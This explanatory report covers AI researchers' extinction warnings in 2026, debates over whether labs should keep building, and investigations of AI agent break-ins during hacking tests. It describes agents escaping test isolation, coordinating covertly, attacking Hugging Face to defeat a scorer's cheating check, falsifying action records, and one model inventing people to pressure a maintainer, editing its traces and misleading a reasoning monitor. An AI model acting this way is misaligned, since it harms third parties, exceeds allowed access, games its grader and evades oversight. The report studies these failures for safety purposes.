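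Supporters of faster development dispute that last condition. They argue that more capable AI helps researchers build better safety tools, according to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. If they are right, slowing capabilities research would slow alignment research too, and Chughtai's remedy would gain less time than it seems to. His premise that capabilities are outpacing the understanding of alignment is also hard to measure. Researchers have benchmarks for capabilities but no agreed scale for how well they understand alignment, so the premise is an expert's judgement.

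Chughtai thought a safe outcome was possible. Reuters quoted him as saying that it would take coordination to avoid "this manic race" between companies, and that development should proceed at "a speed that society can handle". He also wanted the companies to be more transparent.

### Engels's argument

Josh Engels told an interviewer, "There are no adults in the room," a remark Yicai printed in English. He said frenzied investment and competition were carrying everyone along. According to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), he wrote in his post on X that the chance of AI causing enormous harm within five years was frighteningly high and that the world needs more time.

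Recursive self-improvement is central to Engels's argument. Kanchwala reports that he thought a safe version could bring enormous benefits, but that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliable enough for it. A model with slightly wrong aims could help build its successor, which might inherit the fault or make it worse.

As evidence, Engels cited recent reports of models colluding with each other, hacking into companies, hiding what they had done and manipulating people. These incidents worried him because they showed that increasingly autonomous systems were unreliable, though he did not consider any one of them especially dangerous. Yicai cautions that much of the odd behaviour appeared in tests that researchers had designed to provoke it. That caution does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, whose victim was a real company.

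Engels also thought that AI was becoming less aligned over time. This claim is easier to test than most of what the four said, because researchers could run the same tests on successive models and count how often each one misbehaves. But if Coxon is right that models recognise tests, newer models might score well without being better aligned.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, made a related argument that does not require estimating the odds. Yicai reports that he said a company could lose control of its systems, or the systems could go through a runaway burst of self-improvement, without the public knowing. People learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents got out onto the public internet. Benton thought this level of secrecy unreasonable for a technology that might cause extinction.

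### Likelihood, timing and remedy

| Name | How likely | How soon | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No figure of his own; says AI's builders believe it "could" kill everyone | Loss of control possible by the end of 2027, extinction by the end of the decade | Pacing agreements between US labs, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities |
| Chughtai | No figure; says AI "has the potential to kill us all" | No date; time may be running out | Coordinated pacing and more transparency |
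| Engels | More than 20 per cent for loss of control | No date for loss of control; enormous harm possible within five years | Pacing, with better checks on how well aligned current systems are |

Engels was the only one of the three to give a probability, 20 per cent, which Yicai reports as a view he had long held. He gave no deadline for it and no probability for his five-year warning, so he did not claim a 20 per cent chance of disaster within five years. Loss of control is also a different outcome from extinction.

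All three wanted AI development to slow down, but only Coxon raised the possibility of a ban. Chughtai wanted development to go no faster than society can handle, while Engels wanted capabilities to grow no faster than researchers' ability to align AI. A perfectly obedient AI that put millions of people out of work in a year would meet Engels's standard but not Chughtai's.

### Capabilities and safety researchers as witnesses

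Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher", according to ChinaTechNews's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). This is one reason his warning seemed more surprising than the others. People often go into AI safety because they already fear the technology, whereas Coxon had chosen to make models more capable. But the same profile says he came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, while at school. He had known the argument for about a decade, and the danger had come to seem closer.

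His job gave him useful evidence about speed, because pretraining researchers can see what a lab expects of its next models before the public does. It gave him less insight into whether alignment methods will work, and Engels is a better source on that. According to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, his work at Google DeepMind included alignment stress testing, which means looking for conditions under which a model stops behaving well. Chughtai had also worked on alignment there.

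Coxon's testimony therefore differs from theirs mainly in subject. All three could report what they saw at work, but they had to go well beyond it to reach a conclusion about human survival. That conclusion also depends on how governments would respond and how well societies could defend themselves, and their jobs gave them no special knowledge of either.

The three are not fully independent of one another, so their agreement counts for less than if each had brought separate evidence. They drew on many of the same public incidents, and Chughtai echoed Coxon's wording when he wrote that he "too" was extremely concerned and that he "earnestly" believed AI could kill everyone. Even so, they had worked at three competing companies between them, and none reported having seen a lab that knew how to make superintelligence safe.

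## The argument for sharing the fear and staying

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by agreeing with him about the danger, while still working there themselves. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to stop helping a company build it, so anyone who stays needs an argument that the company's work makes that outcome less likely.

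### Hubinger's and Marks's replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, judging by the posts' ID numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios also quoted him as saying that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

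Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate, and critics doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of such an event. His remark about the plan is better evidence, because he runs the research in question and would very probably know if a plan existed. He also made the admission while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), an AFP report, says Hubinger described the risk from current models as "low"; his warning was about later ones. He had held much the same view since at least November 2025. Posting as evhub (2025), he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. His fear therefore predates both the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's posts. He had also shared it with colleagues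 at Anthropic, in the document from which he adapted the post.

Samuel Marks posted his own thread a little over six hours after Coxon. He leads work on overseeing AI systems, including those whose output people cannot easily check. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

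If Marks is right about seniority, the fear is not confined to junior staff, though he gave no figures. Senior people may be afraid because they know more about what is coming, or because they joined early, when a small company founded on worries about AI attracted mostly people who shared them. An anonymous survey that recorded both rank and year of joining could separate these explanations.

Marks also wrote that nobody can yet reliably align such systems, and that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Such training makes good behaviour more likely in situations like those the developers thought to include, but does not guarantee it in others. As evidence, he pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked.

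He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Only the fear of competitors could justify their conduct, and the case for staying depends on it.

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) saw Coxon and Hubinger as caught in the same trap. Neither thinks a company can safely stop alone, because that would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon decided that this did not justify carrying on, while Hubinger, in Stanciuc's reading, decided that it did.

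Coxon's and Hubinger's jobs may matter as much as their judgement. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure slowed the race very slightly. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose alignment research and no competitor would slow down. One can therefore consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay. Joe Benton is a harder case for people who defend staying, because he led a safety team at Anthropic and still concluded that he should leave to work for an outside evaluator.

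### What the companies said

The companies said very little about the resignations. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), which collects the responses, Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. Google had not answered a request for comment about Bilal Chughtai when the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed Bloomberg's story about him on 15 September.

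None of these responses contradicts what the researchers said, but a refusal to comment is weak evidence of agreement. Companies rarely discuss people who have just left, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to keep quiet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," paddo reports. He had published his own proposal the day before.

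### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) begins with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He then argues that companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate. He had previously dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable.

Two developments had changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through an early form of recursive self-improvement. He said this was happening across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

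The other development was the break-in at Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, because similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at his own company.

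Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how well aligned its models and training processes are. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
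2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He also explained why he supports slowing down now but saw little sense in it in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) highlighted his statement that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly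 reduce the risk.

Amodei and Coxon agree on much of the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They also differ over who should decide. Coxon objected to private companies launching this gamble at all. Under the only step Amodei put into effect immediately, Anthropic still sets its own pace while outsiders watch.

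Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the essay, but several commentators did not. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) noted that Amodei had conceded that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the proposed measures would deal with the risk Amodei had described. An evaluator in the office can report that a model is behaving strangely, but may be no better than the staff at explaining why.

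### The case for a careful lab at the front

Two months later, Amodei (2026) gave a fuller argument for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Amodei also argues that one company's refusal would not prevent powerful AI, since many organisations can build it, but that a careful company can change how the others build it.

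It can do so partly through research. The most useful alignment experiments need the most capable models, because weaker ones may not yet show the faults that matter. A leading lab has such models before anyone else and can publish what it learns. Amodei adds that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

A leading lab can also set norms, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but this is Amodei's account of his own success, which the companies that lost recruits could confirm or deny.

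Finally, governments listen to successful companies. CA23 (2026), a critic of Anthropic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A lab that stopped would lose much of this influence. Downes reports the company's position that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation.

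This argument holds only if building AI carefully works. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Hubinger's admission makes the complaint serious, because if nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, a company can be careful in every way it knows and still fail. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a company can be the best available alternative and still be inadequate. He thought Anthropic's approach made sense if the problem mainly needs competence and concern for safety, but that the outlook was grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

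### When a careful lab makes things worse

In the invented example used earlier, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careless lab leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. A careful lab with an even chance of leading would cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent by entering.

But another strong competitor may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. Entry lowers the risk only if this adds less than 5 points to both figures. If it adds 3 points, they become 23 and 13 per cent, and the average is 18. If it adds 7 points, the average is 22 per cent, and the lab has made disaster more likely despite being more careful than its rivals.

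| Effect of faster racing on both figures | Risk if the careful lab stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% |
| 3 points | 20% | 18% |
| 5 points | 20% | 20% |
| 7 points | 20% | 22% |

There is some evidence of a gap between careful and careless labs, at least with present models. OpenAI's agents carried out the summer's worst attack, and CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's, despite thinking Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed. But Anthropic has disclosed that its own models hacked three organisations during testing, and everyday good behaviour may be weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. If the careful lab's figure were 18 per cent instead of 10, entering would remove only 1 point, and a very small increase in speed would cancel that.

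In September 2026, Anthropic seems to have an even chance of leading the race. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning, but Nolan reported that OpenAI had started training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. A lead is useful only if it is long enough to use for safety work. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If both are right, winning would provide very little of the time Amodei thinks alignment needs, and most of it would have to come from an agreement.

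How much staying speeds up the field is the hardest of the numbers to estimate, and nobody has measured it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, which would make speed less harmful. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when the models don't. Internal records could provide direct evidence that competition adds to the danger if they showed that either company shortened its safety tests whenever the other was about to release a model.

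The example so far leaves out the race to the top, which might lower the careless lab's risk. If competitors copied enough good practice to bring their risk down from 20 to 16 per cent, the careful lab's entry would reduce the overall risk to 13 per cent, before counting any effect of speed. The careful lab could then add up to 7 points of risk by speeding up the race without doing net harm. Amodei's case is therefore much stronger if Anthropic changes how its rivals behave than if it simply tries to beat them. He insists that by a race to the top he means changing rivals' behaviour, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

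### An argument available to every lab

Any competitor can use the same reasoning. Each lab knows its own good intentions better than its rivals', and each has a financial interest in believing that it is the careful one. Marks attributed the fear of less responsible competitors to AI companies in general, so Anthropic is probably not the only one making this argument.

Suppose three labs enter for this reason, but none is more careful than the labs already racing, and each adds 2 percentage points of risk by speeding up the race. The risk rises from 20 to 26 per cent, although each lab expected its entry to lower it. This can happen without any dishonesty if each lab overestimates how careful it is.

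One reply is that an argument can be true for one company even if others misuse it. A careless lab that calls itself careful is factually wrong, and outsiders could show this by comparing how labs test their models, how they respond to faults, and how often they delay releases. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help by giving the public better evidence than each company's opinion of itself.

In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) finds that reply inadequate. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors matter because a government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can do little more than embarrass it. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's moral concerns cannot be reconciled with his self-interest, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's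 share sale. Nolan reported that the sale could value the company at nearly $2 trillion.

Defenders of building can also reply that careless labs will go ahead with or without a justification, so a careful lab gains nothing by refusing to use the argument. This reply is persuasive about companies that care only about profit, but less so about people who would hesitate without a respectable reason to continue. Coxon described many such people at Anthropic, and the belief that somebody worse would do the work anyway may be what keeps them working.

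Amodei extends the reasoning to countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Their governments can say the same about the United States, which is one reason his third step is likely to be the hardest.

### The pledge to halt

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and make the industry less safe. Amodei's later essays are consistent with that argument, since he called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

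In March 2025, less than a year before the change, Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic's commitments had so far "held up pretty well", and contrasted the company with some of its competitors. Anthropic dropped its promise openly, which is better than breaking it in secret. But part of the case for a careful lab is that it will hold back when others would not, and a public commitment to do so was one of the few ways outsiders could tell such a lab from its rivals.

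The company gives the same reason for staying in the race as for entering it. In the invented example, if a careful lab halts, a careless one takes the lead and the risk rises from 15 per cent back to 20. As long as a less careful rival exists, this reasoning can justify continuing at almost any level of danger. The exception is when the lab adds more risk by speeding up the race than it removes by being careful, and the lab itself is badly placed to judge whether it does.

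Anthropic can still choose to pause. Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This commitment is much weaker than the old pledge, which required Anthropic to stop if it could not control the risks itself. Now it can continue until it concludes that nobody could. Hubinger's statement that there is not yet a plan for superintelligence would not meet the new condition, because a company without a plan can still hope to find one.

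## The argument that this is a security problem

Jacob Coxon told Wired that incidents such as July's break-in at Hugging Face had helped prompt him to speak out, but stressed that the problem was broader. Computer security professionals drew a different lesson from the same incidents. Hall interviewed two of them for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, published in Scientific American three days after Coxon resigned.

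Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". If the immediate risk is that AI agents access systems they shouldn't, better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg said alignment looks much harder to work on than security, and declined to predict the future. His argument is about priorities and doesn't contradict Coxon, whose forecast concerned models that do not exist yet.

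Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, conceded more, saying that when 10,000 agents coordinate, a sufficiently motivated and clever collective "will figure out a way". Hall added that companies developed their defences against human attackers, who eventually have to sleep.

The risk of an escape grows with the number of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out of its test environment. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can tell the others how it got out.

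Trail of Bits and HackerOne sell security services, so their staff have a reason to see the incidents as a security problem. Alignment researchers have a similar reason to see an alignment problem, so the details of the incidents matter more than the interpreter's profession.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

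The agents got around both restrictions. From 8 July they communicated on an unauthorised message board, and within days they had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, saying the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and had broken in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026).

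Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, reading messages and transcripts with the help of AI tools. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Few of the 700 needed to steal an answer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. According to METR's investigators, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get past its check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the effort did not raise their scores.

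"Hyperfocused" also described some agents poorly. They risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain as excessive zeal for an assignment. Others tried to deceive the automated scorer by falsifying the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Such records can also mislead human readers, although Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the same work, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

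OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators wrote that it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. The agreement also excluded the question of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but not of how much poor security was to blame.

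OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, blames failures in both security and alignment. In late May, staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for this test. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

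On the alignment side, OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced the cheating. Better monitoring might have stopped the attack, but the model already tended to cheat when the test began.

### Anthropic's two assessments

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises much like ExploitGym's. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests.

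Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic reasoned that it is arguably reasonable for a model to treat a real company as part of the exercise if the model has been told it cannot reach the outside world.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew much of that defence. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for "biased reasoning", meaning that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and for recklessness, meaning that they would do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

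The new assessment appeared the day after Coxon resigned but was not a reply to him. Anthropic had already announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it was analysing the incidents in depth.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

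In a related experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore recognise a real system, but it tended not to when doing so would have meant giving up.

An internal research model had looked better in July because it stopped its attack after realising the target was real. Anthropic had given this as one reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers re-ran the model from various points in the attack, it usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

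Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently again. It recognised that its target was a real company, assumed, without checking, that the exercise included it, and attacked. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. This result best supports the security experts, because any company can easily write clearer instructions.

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the assigned task. It considered the incidents more severe examples of faults it already knew about, not a new kind of misalignment.

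### What a security failure explains

Claude reached real companies through the faulty connection. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. The attacks lasted so long and went unnoticed because monitoring was poor. Two of the affected organisations had detected nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

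A faulty connection doesn't explain why the models kept going. A human tester who strayed from a practice network into a stranger's database would be expected to stop and ask someone, but Mythos 5 found reasons to think the database wasn't real.

A choice Anthropic made during training may be part of the explanation. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 and rewarded one of them for accepting failure on impossible tasks. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment. Better network security would have kept the model away from real companies, but it would not have changed how the model reasoned.

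OpenAI's case is harder to blame on carelessness, because the company had tested its isolation and the agents still got past it. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task. One of them hesitated, then proceeded when another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. Others saw the same messages and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Since all of them had a similar opportunity, opportunity alone cannot explain what they did.

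### A test with the internet switched on

An incident in Britain comes closer to distinguishing between the two explanations. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed them to use the internet. No agent broke out of its test environment, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

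In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that its models had concealed nothing therefore holds for its own four incidents but not for this one. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

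Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the runs to Mythos 5, and AISI attributes the other to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

All seven models had internet access, so access cannot explain the differences between them. Differences in ability might explain some of this variation, since a weaker model may not be able to run a campaign of deception. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, but AISI found that in others the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour severe.

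AISI still concluded that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits, a lesson Dinaburg would recognise. An engineer can build a secure test environment without knowing whether the model inside is malicious, confused or merely persistent.

That argument is persuasive as long as the security measures work whatever the model is like, and some of them do not. Anthropic used one of its AI-based monitors to review the record of Mythos 5's attack on the software repository. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify them as harmless. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, caught this behaviour reliably. But a company that relies on reading its models'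 reasoning needs that reasoning to be honest, which is a matter of alignment.

### What both sides recommend

Whichever explanation is right, the companies' first steps are much the same. They need to isolate their tests, confirm the isolation before starting, watch the agents as they work, and be able to stop them quickly. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also used a pause in training to strengthen its research systems. Both companies have let METR investigate.

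Better-designed tests would also help, because removing broken tasks would take away one of the main pressures towards cheating. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI and Anthropic are also training models to stop when a task is impossible. An alignment researcher would want this for its own sake, and a security engineer would welcome having fewer attacks to block.

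The security view had wide support in the industry before Coxon resigned. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that on 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter on cyberdefence. Trail of Bits and HackerOne also signed. TechInformed later reported more than 150 signatories, including Hugging Face.

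OpenAI's signed statement *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months and that defenders have limited time to prepare. It calls on every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and on governments to pay for the defence of hospitals, water utilities and other essential services. It also calls on AI companies to give defenders access to capable models and make it possible to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.

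Coxon could agree with all of this and still think it far too little, because the signatories do not ask anyone to train models differently or to slow down. They write mainly about attackers who use AI on purpose, and want governments to "impose costs" on them. But nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had wanted their agents to attack a real company, and punishing attackers does little to prevent that kind of attack. Stronger defences at the target would help whether or not anyone intended the attack.

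### Which future incidents would settle it

The security explanation would gain support if break-ins became rare as companies improved isolation and monitoring, even while models became more capable. It would also gain support if investigators kept tracing incidents to ordinary mistakes, and if agents reliably followed clear instructions about what was off limits.

Incidents in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on, would suggest an alignment problem rather than a security problem. So would agents that crossed an explicit limit, deceived their supervisors, or kept attacking after unambiguous evidence that the target was real. In August AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests, and Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely when nobody had instructed a model to conduct a cyberattack.

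Even incidents of that kind would fall far short of extinction. In the summer's cases the agents were trying to pass tests, and nothing suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. However, some of OpenAI's agents began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, whether or not they helped with the agent's own task. This is the observation that best supports Coxon. If later agents did this for months and hid it from their operators, the security experts' comparison with familiar threats would look much weaker.

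A year with few or no incidents would be hard to interpret. Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents and found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The lower rates suggest progress, but an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

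XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell when someone is testing them. Coxon had already warned about this awareness. Giving the newer models access to real systems would help settle the question, but after July AISI is tightening its controls on that kind of access.

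## The argument that the extinction estimates are unfounded

The security experts mostly did not discuss extinction, but Nathan Lambert did. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Lambert (2026) called the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing" in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Lambert has trained language models outside the frontier labs. According to his newsletter, Interconnects, he runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that does open research into frontier AI, and previously led post-training (the stages after pretraining) for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI.

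Lambert takes AI-caused disasters seriously. He thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating, and that it would be harmful to stop discussing them just because no such disaster has happened yet. Donald Trump, by contrast, called such warnings "hoaxes" the following week. One of Lambert's complaints is that people often mean very different things by "existential risk". He gave Evan Hubinger credit for at least writing plainly that AI could "kill all humans".

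Lambert also thinks Coxon was sincere, and objected to people who attacked Coxon over his personal life and the details of his X account. He accepts that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, though he is not sure they are a majority. He questions their judgement, especially their belief in recursive self-improvement.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert wrote that nobody has proved that recursive self-improvement causes the risks these researchers forecast. He had described his alternative to a runaway loop earlier in 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Such a loop requires AI that keeps improving itself, gains that grow with each round, and no build-up of friction. Lambert agrees that models already help to build their successors, but he expects friction to cancel out much of the gain, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

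Some of the friction comes from narrow targets. An AI agent can lower a model's error on one test, but the resulting model may be no more useful to users. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job speeds up by a factor of

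1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If agents could divide 90 per cent of AI research among themselves, ten agents would make it about 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents about 9.2 times. Even 10,000 agents would make it slightly less than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before.

People would also keep control of the budget. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but he thinks companies are unlikely to let AI models run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

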